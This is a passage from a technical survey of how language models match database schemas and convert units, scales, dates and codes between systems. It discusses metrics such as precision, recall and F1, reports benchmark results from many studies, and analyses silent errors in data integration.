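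The first rule is a procedure that needs a source for the tax, here Yahoo. The second specifies what Quicken's figure means but not where to find the tax. If b is 100 and no tax figure is available, we can conclude from it only that p and t add up to 100.

With global-as-view, the system can usually answer a query by replacing each global term with its definition, but adding a source may force engineers to rewrite several definitions. With local-as-view, a new source needs only its own rule, but working out how to combine sources to answer a query is computationally hard.

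A combined form, GLAV, allows several tables on both sides of a rule. Buss, Safari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models*, show why this matters. Their source has one table of medicines and one of clinical trials, linked by a drug number. Simplified, their rule is:

meds(i, g) and trial(i, f, m, d, y) and y > 1990 → there is a k such that drugs(k, brand(g)) and clinical_trials(k, f, date(m, d, y))

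Here g is the drug's generic name, f is another detail of the trial, and m, d and y give the trial's date. The shared i selects the trials of each drug, and the shared k keeps drug and trial together in the target. If a mediator uses two simpler rules, one for each table, it loses both links. The target then doesn't record which trial tested which drug, and it also includes drugs with no trial after 1990. Each record looks correct on its own, so only a check on the links between tables would expose the missing connection between drugs and trials.

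These rules can express a difference in meaning exactly, but only if the person writing them already knows about it. For example, the format of Quicken's records does not show that the profits in them are before tax.

### Identical records with different meanings

Suppose two suppliers send price lists with the same schema, a product name and a number called `price`. Both lists contain one record, product A with a price of 3. The first supplier means dollars and the second means thousands of yen. The buyer's system needs dollars, so the correct outputs are 3 and 28.80.

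A program given only the schemas and the records receives the same input in both cases. If it is deterministic, it gives the same output and is wrong for at least one supplier. In the notation used for the weather record, T(t(x)) is what the translation means to the buyer. Let S₁(x) and S₂(x) be what the two suppliers mean. To be right both times, the program would need T(t(x)) to equal both S₁(x) and S₂(x), which is impossible because S₁(x) ≠ S₂(x).

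A language model's output can vary between calls, but this does not help, because identical input gives each output the same probability for both suppliers. If the model outputs 3 with probability p and 28.80 with probability q, then p + q is at most 1, so its average success over the two suppliers, (p + q)/2, is at most one half. More generally, if a share w of all suppliers who could have sent this list use the most common convention, no program that must output a price can be right more than a share w of the time. A more capable model may be better at guessing which convention is most common, but its accuracy still cannot exceed w.

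Repeated sampling has the same limit. Buss and colleagues match fields by prompting a model several times, changing the column order and sample values each time, and suggest that agreement among the outputs can indicate confidence. This can remove errors caused by the wording of a prompt, but if none of the prompts states the currency, all the outputs may contain the same wrong guess.

The argument also applies to the receiving system, since two buyers may have identical schemas when one wants prices with tax and the other wants them without. Buss and colleagues expect that users will nearly always have to verify mappings because some business rules are not in the schema. An agent that calls a tool has the same difficulty when nobody has documented what a parameter's values mean.

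### When other evidence reveals the convention

The two suppliers are an extreme case, and most real data contain more clues. If the price list also included a litre of milk at 0.2, the dollar reading would give 20 cents and the yen reading $1.92, and a model that knows roughly what milk costs would choose the second. The limit w is then close to 1. How much such clues reveal in practice depends on the data, as the sales of the carmaker Fiat for 1999 show. Firat and colleagues list these figures without units:

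| Database | Recorded sales | Probable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Market Guide | 45,871.5 | Millions of dollars |
| Hoovers | 48,741.0 | Millions of dollars |
| Money Central | 49,274.6 | Millions of dollars |
| Disclosure | 48,402,000 | Thousands of euros |
| Worldscope | 93,719,340,540 | Thousands of lire |

A reader can infer the scale from the size of the number, since no large carmaker has sales of $48,741 a year, but can't infer the currency the same way. A euro was worth almost exactly a dollar at the end of 1999, so reading Disclosure's euros as dollars changes the amount by less than 1%, which is less than the three dollar figures differ from one another. The mistake would do little harm for 1999, but a converter that kept making it would produce larger errors in years when the exchange rate had moved away from parity.

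The lire figure is easier to identify because Worldscope's number is exactly 1,936.27 times Disclosure's, which is the fixed rate of lire to the euro, so the two databases contain the same amount in different currencies. The currency would be much less certain from either figure alone.

Documentation on the same databases is less consistent. The 2002 paper describes all the sources but one as reporting in dollars, which cannot be right for Worldscope's Fiat figure. A year later, Firat lists Worldscope's convention as local currency in thousands, which fits the figure. The lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, which uses figures from the early 1990s, lists it as dollars in thousands. Worldscope may have changed its convention since then, or used different ones for different products. In either case, a model that relied on the wrong document would convert every figure incorrectly and could cite that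 document as support.

Documentation is still among the best evidence of what the data mean. In tests of field matching, Buss and colleagues found that plain-language field descriptions improved a model's results more than any other information they added. But they note that these descriptions may not exist, and Doan and Halevy describe documentation as often "sketchy, incorrect, and outdated". The people who created the data have often retired or forgotten the details. When the telecommunications company GTE wanted to integrate 40 databases with 27,000 fields, planners estimated that finding and documenting the matches without the original developers would take more than 12 person-years.

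Common standards help when a source follows them. A timestamp that ends in Z specifies its time zone, and a company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission use standard accounting principles. But the same company may define profit differently in a press release, so a mediator needs to distinguish between the filing and the press release.

Evidence can settle what a field means only if it would have been different under the other convention. A reliable statement from the data's owner helps, as does a single item whose value in both systems is known. More records of unfamiliar products do not help, nor does a stricter schema that still omits the currency. In Doan and Halevy's example, the second database already lists a house in Atlanta at 370,800 under the same agent. If this is the same house as in the first database, the listing confirms that the list price includes the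 3% fee, which field names and types could not have shown.

If no such evidence exists, a mediator can ask someone, reject the request, or give only answers that do not depend on the missing fact. Lenzerini defines the certain answers to a query as those that hold in every global database compatible with the sources and the mapping. The same idea works for unknown conventions. If product A costs either $3 or $28.80, a mediator can safely report that it costs less than $50, but not that it costs less than $10.

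## How models match the fields of two systems

Before a mediator can convert any values, it must work out which fields in the two systems correspond. Researchers call this schema matching. Suppose an old billing system has an invoice table with three columns: `cust_ref` for the customer who received the goods, `bill_acct` for the account that pays, and `amt`. The new system has `customer_id` and `amount`. The correct pairs are `cust_ref` with `customer_id` and `amt` with `amount`, while `bill_acct` has no counterpart. A model could easily pair `bill_acct` with `customer_id`, since bills go to customers and both columns contain company numbers.

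### The steps of a matching pipeline

The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) sorts the model-based methods into five categories, ranging from a single prompt to several models working together. Many of these methods combine the same few steps.

The first step, serialising, turns each schema into text for a prompt. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, give the model the source's column names, example values, the number of distinct values in each column, and the rows with the fewest missing values. They describe the target by its field names, types and definitions. Privacy rules often keep patient data out of prompts, so Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues (2024), in *Schema Matching with Large Language Models*, use only names and descriptions. In tests by Buss and colleagues, example values slightly lowered scores with a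 single prompt but were more useful when the system combined several prompts with different samples.

Large schemas have too many possible pairs to examine one by one. In the version that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMATCH*, use, the hospital database MIMIC-III has 324 columns and OMOP, a common format for health data, has 432, which makes 139,968 pairs. A retrieval step therefore draws up a short list of candidates for each column. Gungor, Paulsen and Kang (2025), in *SCHEMORA*, do this as follows:

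1. A model rewrites each column name in plainer words, so that `loc_id` becomes "location identification". It then writes others that avoid the words of the original, so that `ward_id` can become "location id".
2. One search finds target columns with similar meanings, and another finds those that share words. Each returns up to 50 candidates for each name.
3. A model selects the relevant tables, which removes many copies of columns like `patient_id` that occur in several tables.
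4. The model ranks the remaining candidates.

The right field came first for 54% of columns when each column had three rewritten names, compared with 37% when it had one. If the short list does not include the right field, no later step can choose it.

A prompt that asks a model to match columns can include a single pair of columns, two whole tables, or something in between. Parciak and colleagues defined a match as a pair of columns whose values can be converted in both directions, and asked the model to answer yes, no or no decision. Asking about one pair at a time gave the worst results, probably because the prompt left out the alternatives. For example, `bill_acct` looks like a good match for `customer_id` until `cust_ref` appears beside it. With two whole tables in one prompt, GPT-4 answered yes or no for only 3% of the pairs. It did best when the prompt listed all the source columns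 and a single target column.

Next, the system scores and filters the proposals. In *Group, Embed and Reason*, Chakraborty, Mujumdar and colleagues (2025) have the model justify each match. Their software then deletes fields that the model invented, pairs whose names and descriptions have little in common, and pairs with a weak justification. In a test on Medicare claims, the similarity filter removed the model's match between the amount paid on a claim and the number of procedures, and the justification filter removed its match between the end date of a claim and the patient's date of death. Such filters work well on absurd pairs, but they would probably let through a match between a billing account and a customer, because the two are closely related.

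Two source columns can also end up with the same target. Buss and colleagues address this by matching in both directions, first looking for a target for each source column and then swapping the roles of the tables. With invented scores, the billing example could look like this:

| Pair | Source to target | Target to source | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bill_acct` and `customer_id` | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
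| `cust_ref` and `customer_id` | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The wrong pair scores higher in the first direction, but the right pair has the higher average and product. If a pair appears in only one direction, averaging halves its score and multiplying reduces it to zero. A third method, stable matching, uses only the rankings to look for a set of pairs in which no source and target column rank each other above their assigned partners. Here `customer_id` is matched with `cust_ref`, and `bill_acct` is matched with its next-ranked column or left unmatched. None of these methods helps if a misleading description puts the wrong pair first in both directions.

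### What precision, recall and F1 leave out

Parciak and colleagues tested their prompts on nine pairs of tables from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the hospital database, and OMOP. Of 1,839 possible pairs of columns, 49 were true matches. With the best prompt, GPT-4 proposed an average of 84 matches, of which about 38 were right. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, here 38.4/84, or 46%. Recall is the share of true matches that the system finds, here 38.4/49, or 78%. F1 combines the two:

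F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.58

The published F1, averaged over the nine table pairs, is also 0.58. Comparing column names by spelling alone scored 0.34. The model made about 46 wrong proposals but missed only 11 matches, an imbalance that F1 does not show.

F1 weights precision and recall equally. Suppose 20 of a target's 25 fields have a counterpart in the source. One matcher fills 16 of them correctly and leaves the rest empty, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8. Another fills all 20 correctly but also fills the five fields that have no counterpart, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1. Both have an F1 of 0.89, but only the second writes wrong data.

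The difference matters because of what happens to the data afterwards. Suppose company 101 pays the bills of its subsidiaries, 102 and 103:

| Invoice | `cust_ref` | `bill_acct` | `amt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 400 |
| 2 | 102 | 101 | 300 |
| 3 | 103 | 101 | 200 |
| 4 | 104 | 104 | 100 |

After the transfer, the new system reports revenue by `customer_id`:

| Customer | Right match | No match | `bill_acct` taken for customer |
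|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 400 | 0 | 900 |
| 102 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 103 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 104 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Unknown | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the matcher finds no counterpart for `customer_id`, the column stays empty and someone will look for the missing field. If it chooses `bill_acct`, the revenue attributed to company 101 more than doubles, and the two subsidiaries appear to have bought nothing. Every value in the column is still a real company number, and the grand total is correct.

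F1 is lower for the wrong match (0.50) than for the missing one (0.67), because the wrong match counts as both a wrong pair and a missing pair. But a matcher that found one of three true matches and proposed nothing else would also score 0.50.

Choosing a method by its F1 can increase the number of silent errors. Buss and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model, to match Synthea, a set of synthetic patient records, to OMOP. Matching in one direction gave a precision of 0.57, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.70. Stable matching in both directions raised precision to 0.78 but lowered recall to 0.52 and F1 to 0.60. The simpler one-direction method had the higher F1, but 43% of its matches were wrong, compared with 22% for stable matching.

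When a person reviews the proposed matches, recall is valuable because rejecting a wrong match often takes less effort than finding a missing one, as Buss and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues also consider recall more important than precision for most industrial uses. *Discovering Relationships in Data Lakes Using Large Language Models* (2026) counts a search as successful if a correct match is among the first five suggestions, on the assumption that a person can check five. Without a reviewer, only the first suggestion matters. In the best configuration that Gungor and colleagues tested, the right field was among the first five suggestions for 80% of the columns, but in first place for only 54%.

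### Perfect scores on small tables

By 2026, a model could match simple tables without error. Steiner and Bizer gave GPT-5.2 nine public datasets on video games, companies and music, each a single table with five to ten columns. Graduate students had already found 67 correspondences by hand, and GPT-5.2 found the same 67 for about two cents per subject. Two datasets had column names like "Attribute_1", so the model had to work from the values, for example by telling a company's assets from its revenue by their size. A matcher that compared names scored an F1 of 0.32, and one that compared values scored 0.19.

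The students had little trouble with these tables either. Steiner and Bizer note that the test included only one-to-one matches and that GPT-5.2 may have seen the public data in training. Even if the 67 fields were a random sample of all such fields, a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%.

Schemas with many tables are much harder to match than single tables. Using GPT-4o-mini and the same method throughout, Wang and colleagues got an F1 of 0.83 to 0.97 on four pairs of single tables, but only 0.30 to 0.37 on five health schemas, each matched to OMOP's 39 tables. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, but both tests used it, so the gap must come from the schemas. *ConStruM* (2026) rebuilt an earlier system, Matchmaker, with GPT-4.1 and tested it on MIMIC-III and OMOP. The rebuilt system had to name a target in each of 155 decisions. It was right in 61.3%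 of them and wrong in about 60.

Some apparent errors in such tests are errors in the answer key. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the key for the Medicare data did not accept a match between two columns that both contain the date of death, but did accept one between an allowed charge and the identifier of a doctor or other provider.

### Errors that pass from step to step

Matching is often one step of several, and later steps build on its mistakes. Korini (2026), in *SINT-Flow*, measured this in a system that merges a collection of tables into one schema. In the version that worked best with GPT-5.2, the model does the following:

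1. It splits tables that describe two kinds of thing, such as events and venues.
2. It matches the columns of every pair of tables.
3. It groups the tables that describe the same kind of thing.
4. It chooses one name for each group of matching columns.
5. It produces the joint schema and a mapping from every original column to it.

On ten tasks with 93 tables, the matching step had an F1 of 0.95, but the final mapping had an F1 of 0.84. Korini found that 71% of the errors in the final mappings came from earlier steps, mainly splitting and matching, and the other 29% came from the last step.

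A single wrong match can create many wrong pairs because the system puts all columns linked by matches into one group. If `zipcode` in one table matches `code` in a second and `zip` in a third, all three columns join one group. In one case, GPT-5.2 matched a column of web addresses for parks to one for events. If each belongs to a group of five columns, the wrong match merges the groups and creates 5 × 5 = 25 wrong pairs. The joint schema then has one web address field where it needs two.

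Dividing the work into steps was still worthwhile. When Korini had GPT-5.2 do the whole task in one prompt, the best F1 was 0.74.

Some of the remaining wrong matches resemble the billing account example. In flight data, GPT-5.2 matched a column of arrival airports to a column of all airports. Both contain the same three-letter codes, so the difference was not visible in the values. Parciak and colleagues had found a similar problem with the older models, which tended to match two date columns even when the dates belonged to clearly different events.

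### What voting and review can remove

A common remedy is to run the same prompt several times and keep a match only if most runs propose it. Suppose each run independently has probability e of proposing a particular wrong match. The probability that at least two of three runs propose it is 3e² − 2e³. Voting therefore makes occasional errors less likely to be kept but frequent ones more likely. It lowers the chance of keeping the wrong match from 10% to 2.8% when e is 0.1, but raises it from 80% to 90% when e is 0.8.

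Larsen and Moghaddam credit Parciak and colleagues (2024) with finding that majority voting reduced hallucination from 24% to 8%, but the Parciak paper does not contain these figures. Parciak and colleagues used a vote of three in every experiment and reported no results without voting. By the formula above, three votes would reduce a rate of 24% only to about 15%, so the 8% figure probably comes from a different set-up or way of counting.

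Korini did make such a comparison, running every step three times. Voting raised the F1 of the final mappings from 0.81 to 0.84 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.71 to 0.84 for a smaller open model, Qwen-3.6-27B. The gain for GPT-5.2 is no larger than the variation between its runs (a standard deviation of 0.03), so it may be partly due to chance.

A review of the matches helped GPT-5.2 more. Before a column joins a group, Korini's software checks whether it also matches another member of the group. If it doesn't, the software prompts the model to recheck the match. This review raised the mapping's F1 from 0.75 to 0.85 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.93 for Qwen. It removed the match between park and event addresses, but also a correct match between two columns for a show's closing date, because one contained dates and the other the words "Open Run".

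### Public tests and private data

Most of these tests use public data, which may be easier for a model than a company's own. Kayali and Tatbul (2024), in *Mind the Data Gap*, built a test set called Goby from the files of a business that promoted events. Goby has 1,187 tables and 23,203 columns. The team that assembled the data labelled 40% of the columns and left the others unlabelled because they did not matter for the task. The model has to give a column the right label from a fixed list. This is close to schema matching, since two columns with the same label correspond to each other. GPT-3.5 did much worse on Goby than on VizNet, a collection of public tables:

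| | Goby | VizNet |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 77.1% | 91.2% |
| Recall | 70.0% | 88.8% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Of the labels the model gave, 23% were wrong on the company's data and 9% were wrong on the public data. A business that relied on the public test would expect fewer than half the errors it got.

Kayali and Tatbul consider two explanations. The model may have seen the public tables during training, or the company's data may differ from what is on the web. They lean towards the second, partly because an earlier study found that performance changed little on public data published after a model's training.

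When they arranged the labels in a hierarchy and put the whole hierarchy in the prompt, the F1 on Goby rose to 0.85. However, the scoring rule they describe for this test also accepts a label from the same branch as the right one. A postcode column labelled as a city would count as correct under such a rule, so part of the gain may come from the scoring.

Goby is still difficult for newer models. Korini ran GPT-5.2 on samples of it, in a harder task that also required building the joint schema. F1 fell from 0.83 with 25 tables to 0.69 with 100. Recall fell from 0.83 to 0.63, while precision fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. As the groups of columns grew, the review step rejected more correct matches, so many of the additional errors were missed matches.

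*Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (Monka, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) reports results from Bosch with the GPT-5.4 models. On Valentine, a public collection of column-matching tests, the paper's ranking method put a correct column first every time, and the paper calls this kind of data "the easy corner". Bosch's own task was to match vehicle records rather than columns across catalogues. For example, one record lists a Fiat Panda with a 1000 cc engine and a range of years, while the other lists a 1.0 litre engine and a single build date.

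The study also includes an artificial test in which the most similar description always belongs to the wrong entry. GPT-5.4-mini, choosing from about 12,000 entries, got 69% of the records wrong. The full-size GPT-5.4 also mostly chose entries that broke a basic rule, such as having a different engine size. When software first removed the entries that broke the rules, the small model's error rate fell to 27%. Most of the remaining errors were on records that lacked the number needed to identify the right entry. The test is deliberately extreme, so these rates do not apply to ordinary data, but they suggest that using a larger model is not enough to remove the preference for similar descriptions. On real records from seven vehicle makes, the method with rules had an average F1 of 0.70.

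## How models convert units, scales, dates and codes

After pairing two fields correctly, a mediator still has to put the right value in the target field. Two experiments, one on farm data and one on web services, compared direct conversion of each record with conversion by generated adapters.

### Hectares to acres

Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability*, had models convert the boundaries of 222 real farm fields from farm machinery maker John Deere's format to GeoJSON, a common format for map data. The first of four versions of the task required only the boundary, the second added the field's identifier, and the third added its area in hectares. The fourth required the area in acres, although the input gave it in hectares.

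The score, pass@1, is the share of records that a model converts correctly at the first attempt, here averaged over three runs. Falcão and colleagues selected 13 open models, dropped one that they had included by mistake, and reported results for the other 12. These four did best overall:

| Model | Method | Boundary | With identifier | With hectares | With acres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Direct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
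| | Adapter | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | Direct | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0 |
| | Adapter | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | Direct | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0 |
| | Adapter | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Codestral 22B | Direct | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0 |
| | Adapter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

Several models improved at direct conversion as the task grew, probably because they copied extra field details into the output, which the first version counted as an error.

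No model got any record right when it converted hectares to acres directly, without running code. Strict scoring, rather than a failure to understand units, probably explains much of this. A rounding difference counted as an error, and the areas have up to 16 decimal places. To pass, a model had to multiply a number such as 0.0921547167479482 by about 2.47105 and get every digit right. In the first run of this test, many outputs differed from the answer key only in the late decimal places. Falcão and colleagues found that their key had lost precision, rebuilt it and repeated the test, and direct conversion again scored zero. Their failure counts do not separate areas left in hectares from areas that were right to ten digits.

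The published example adds to the doubt, because its expected output converts 0.09215 hectares to 0.2479 acres, about 9% more than the correct 0.2277. The expected outputs can't be this far off for most records, since three quarters of the outputs from Qwen's adapters matched them.

An adapter has an advantage under such scoring because the computer does the multiplication, but the adapter must also use the same conversion factor as the answer key. Using 2.471 instead of 2.47105 changes the result from about the sixth digit on. This may be why Llama 3's adapters fell from 0.90 to 0.01.

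The better model's failures were also more often silent. Across all models, 35% of failures with adapters produced valid output with the wrong content, and most of the rest were crashes or code that did not run. For Qwen's adapters, 92% of failures produced valid but wrong output.

### Ten conversions between web services

Larsen and Moghaddam tested their mediator on ten scenarios with GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. They ignored numeric differences of up to 0.01 when scoring. The overlap between the output's field names and the expected ones was at least 0.98 for every model, so nearly all the errors were in the values. Mean pass@1 was 0.77 for direct conversion and 0.83 for adapters.

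| Scenario | Direct | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Four scenarios on renaming, nesting, missing fields and lists | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Combining several sensors | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Date as text to seconds since 1970 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Weather record to the new version | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Sensor reading from Celsius to Fahrenheit | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Metric names to a common standard | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| All kinds of mismatch combined | 0.56 | 0.61 |

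The adapters' lead comes almost entirely from the date and weather scenarios, both of which require converting a timestamp to seconds. For the Amsterdam record, a model that does this itself has to count 20,627 days, multiply by 86,400 and add 52,200, whereas code can call a library function. The adapters did no better in the sensor scenario, which needs only simple arithmetic. With six models and three runs each, 0.56 and 0.50 are probably ten and nine correct outputs out of 18.

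GPT-5 and the reasoning mode of Grok scored zero on the sensor scenario, while GPT-4o and Grok without reasoning got every direct conversion right. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that reasoning models "overthink" simple tasks and accumulate errors along the way. They did not test this explanation, and some of their other results fit it poorly:

- Both models scored 1.00 on the scenario that combines all kinds of mismatch, which includes unit conversion.
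- Grok with reasoning also scored 1.00 on metric names, where OpenAI's reasoning models mostly failed.
- The mediator's safeguards lowered GPT-5's adapter score on the sensor scenario by 0.33, so without them at least one of its adapters must have been right.

Each scenario has a single expected record, written by hand. A model whose output consistently differed from this record in any way, such as by including an extra field, would score zero even if it converted the temperature correctly.

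The mediator's safeguards normally run only when validation fails, so they miss wrong temperatures that are valid numbers. This is a design flaw, because the fixed conversion rules include the correct formula for Celsius and Fahrenheit, which would have repaired the error. The vote among model outputs would not have helped even if it had run, because it determines only which fields correspond, not their values. In the tests, the safeguards made little difference overall. They raised GPT-5.2's score by 0.33 (one output in three) in two cases. A simple improvement would be to apply the fixed formula to every pair of known units, whether or not validation fails.

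### The number and the unit as separate cues

Studies of simpler tasks give some idea of how unit errors arise. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units in metres, the answer depends on this margin:

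margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

In base-10 logarithms, the numbers in the example contribute +1.96 and the units −2. The margin is therefore −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and length comparisons with a margin near zero, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation. The lengths converted to a common scale explained only about 4%. Changing the parts of the model's internal activity that correspond to differences between numbers and between units also steered its answers more reliably than changing the parts for the converted lengths. The model thus seems to weigh the number and the unit separately instead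 of converting first. The study covers only comparison, not conversion, and none of the models reasoned before answering.

A model that handles a number and its unit separately could easily change the unit without converting the number. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) found that Mistral Small 4 often does this. The study tested five open systems on 1,000 word problems in two versions, one that used the answer's unit throughout and one that gave the quantities in a smaller unit. Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of the first version but only 69.9% of the second. Of its 301 wrong answers on the second version, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, it correctly calculated that 11 boards of 330 centimetres measure 3,630 centimetres in total, then gave the answer as "3630 meters", which a schema that requires a number and a unit of length would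 accept.

The other four systems, including a Qwen3.5 model with only 4 billion parameters, solved 97.1% to 99.9% of the second version, so not all small models have this weakness. Mistral's typical answer to these problems was 11 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), while the Qwen models wrote 168 to 205. Atta-Duncan does not identify the mechanism, but the difference suggests that Mistral usually skipped steps that the Qwen models wrote out.

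Writing out the steps has helped models in other tests. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven older open models for facts such as food prices in various units. For countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 out of 100 on prices per kilogram but only 29 on prices per pound, even though the conversion factor is the same for every food. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning closed most such gaps for the largest models, though it cost up to four times as much. That improvement is another reason to doubt that reasoning caused the zeros on the sensor scenario.

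### Dates and time zones

*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tested how well models convert untidy dates such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" to ISO 8601, the international standard format. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5 got 89% to 98% right and Claude Opus 4.1 got 70% to 92%, though newer models have since replaced both. The best of six conventional date libraries got 36% right. The models reliably produced well-formed dates even when they were wrong, so a format check would have missed most of the errors.

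A Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters scored 100% after training on 50,000 examples, but the same generator produced both the examples and the test. The test left out time zones and dates written only in numbers. No model can reliably convert 03/04/2024 without knowing the source's convention, because it means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States.

Models also make errors in calendar arithmetic. When clocks go forward in the United States, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00, and when they go back, an hour of clock times repeats. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on such cases. Common errors included rounding Kathmandu's UTC offset of 5 hours 45 minutes, choosing the wrong occurrence of a repeated hour, and getting the wrong day across the date line. On 1,000 generated problems, GPT-5-nano used a valid format every time but answered only 76.9% correctly.

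Better formatting can even hide more errors. When the prompt restated the required format, the older open model Phi-4 changed as follows:

| Phi-4's outputs | Plain prompt | Format restated |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 74.6% | 97.8% |
| Correct | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Valid but wrong | 33.8% | 62.0% |

All seven models are small or superseded, and their answers could be at most 128 tokens long, which left little room for working.

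The way a model splits a date into tokens can also affect its accuracy. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them small or old, in five languages. In Hausa, which has little training text, models that broke dates into more awkward fragments made more errors. One of these models splits the month name Oktoba into three pieces. In English and other languages with plenty of training text, fragmentation mattered less than how regularly the model represented the sequence of years internally.

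### Thousands, millions and lakhs

Financial tables often state the scale once, in a heading, rather than beside each figure. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) measured how far figures are from these headings in a long document of rupee accounts, where 666 lines give the scale as lakh (100,000) and 50 give it as crore (10 million). The typical figure is 13 lines below its heading, and the furthest is 143 lines below. Many systems pass a model only short excerpts of a document. If an excerpt omits the heading, the model may misread a figure by a factor of 100, and nothing in the excerpt would reveal the mistake.

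Models also get the scale wrong when they can see it. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, asked ten small open models 1,000 questions each about recent filings by 45 large US companies. Each answer had to give a value, its scale, the page, and an exact quotation containing the number. Software rejected any answer whose quotation was not on the page or did not contain the value. Even so, 944 of the 10,000 answers passed with a wrong value:

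| Error in the answers that passed | Share |
|---|---|
| Right digits, wrong scale or unit | 57% |
| Another period or column of the right line | 30% |
| Wrong item | 13% |

The quotation was genuine in all these cases, so the check did not reject them. Missing information explains few of the scale errors. The page did not state the unit for 30 questions, and excluding these lowers the first share only to 54%.

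Nandula also let each model retry an answer that had failed the check. Retries raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but they never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and they significantly increased it for four models. A retry can pass because the model finds a line that contains its wrong number. In all five models that offer reasoning, using it reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the number fell from 110 to 61 per 1,000 answers.

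Other models choose the right scale but misplace the decimal point. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) reports that models with about 35 billion parameters extracted the right amounts from financial statements but then failed to rescale them. One model gave −1936.82 when the correct answer was −19368.16.

### Laboratory codes and units

In hospital data, the code for a laboratory test can restrict which units make sense. Many hospitals use LOINC, a controlled vocabulary in which 1988-5, for example, stands for the mass of C-reactive protein per volume of serum or plasma. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, an account of a project at German university hospitals, describes the conversion in these steps:

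1. Staff find the LOINC code for each local test name.
2. They rewrite the units in a machine-readable notation, so that "G/L" becomes "10^9/L".
3. They group codes for similar tests, such as 1988-5 and 105126-7, which also covers whole blood.
4. They convert the values to a common unit, for example 1 g/L to 1,000 mg/L.

In the second step, both people and models can confuse "G/L" (billions of cells per litre) with "g/L" (grams per litre), because the two differ only in capitalisation.

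LabBridge, the system presented in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, uses a language model to choose LOINC codes. It searches LOINC for candidates and restricts the model's reasoning to LOINC terms. This should prevent invented codes, but the model can still choose a closely related wrong code. If that code implies a different kind of quantity, the result's unit can reveal the mistake. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* applies this idea to cancer data without a language model, using a table of mismatched codes and units with a corrected code for each pair.

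### Results from newer models

Most of the models in these tests were small, and newer versions have replaced many of the larger ones. The leading models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of the simple errors, especially if both field names state the unit, as `area_ha` and `area_acres` do. Using a better model helps less when the excerpt leaves out a heading needed to interpret the data.

Two studies used newer models on related tasks. *LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain* (2026) had Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 122B convert engineering models from one design tool's format to another's. Both preserved the meaning completely when converting from SysML v2 to Ecore, two such formats. The two language models differed mainly in syntax, which a validator can check. However, this task is more about structure than about units and scales.

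*ForTress* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, a recent leading model, to translate scientific programs from Fortran to Python. Software ran each translation, compared its numbers with the original's, and returned any differences to the model, which could revise the code any number of times. At the end, seven calls to routines in two of the benchmarks still failed, and in two other benchmarks the model never reached reliable numerical agreement. Translating whole programs is much harder than writing a unit formula, but the result suggests that even a strong model benefits from a numerical comparison with the original, and that this does not resolve every difference.

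### One adapter or many direct conversions

Falcão and colleagues consider adapters the more promising method, and Larsen and Moghaddam recommend them for production. An adapter does exact arithmetic, gives the same output every time, and contains a formula that a person can read. But neither team tested whether an adapter could be reused. Falcão and colleagues had the model write new code for each of the 222 fields, and Larsen and Moghaddam turned off adapter storage during their tests. A score of 0.75 therefore means that about three quarters of the adapters worked on the record they were written for. A company that kept just one of them would have had about a one in four chance of keeping a faulty one, at least by that experiment's strict scoring.

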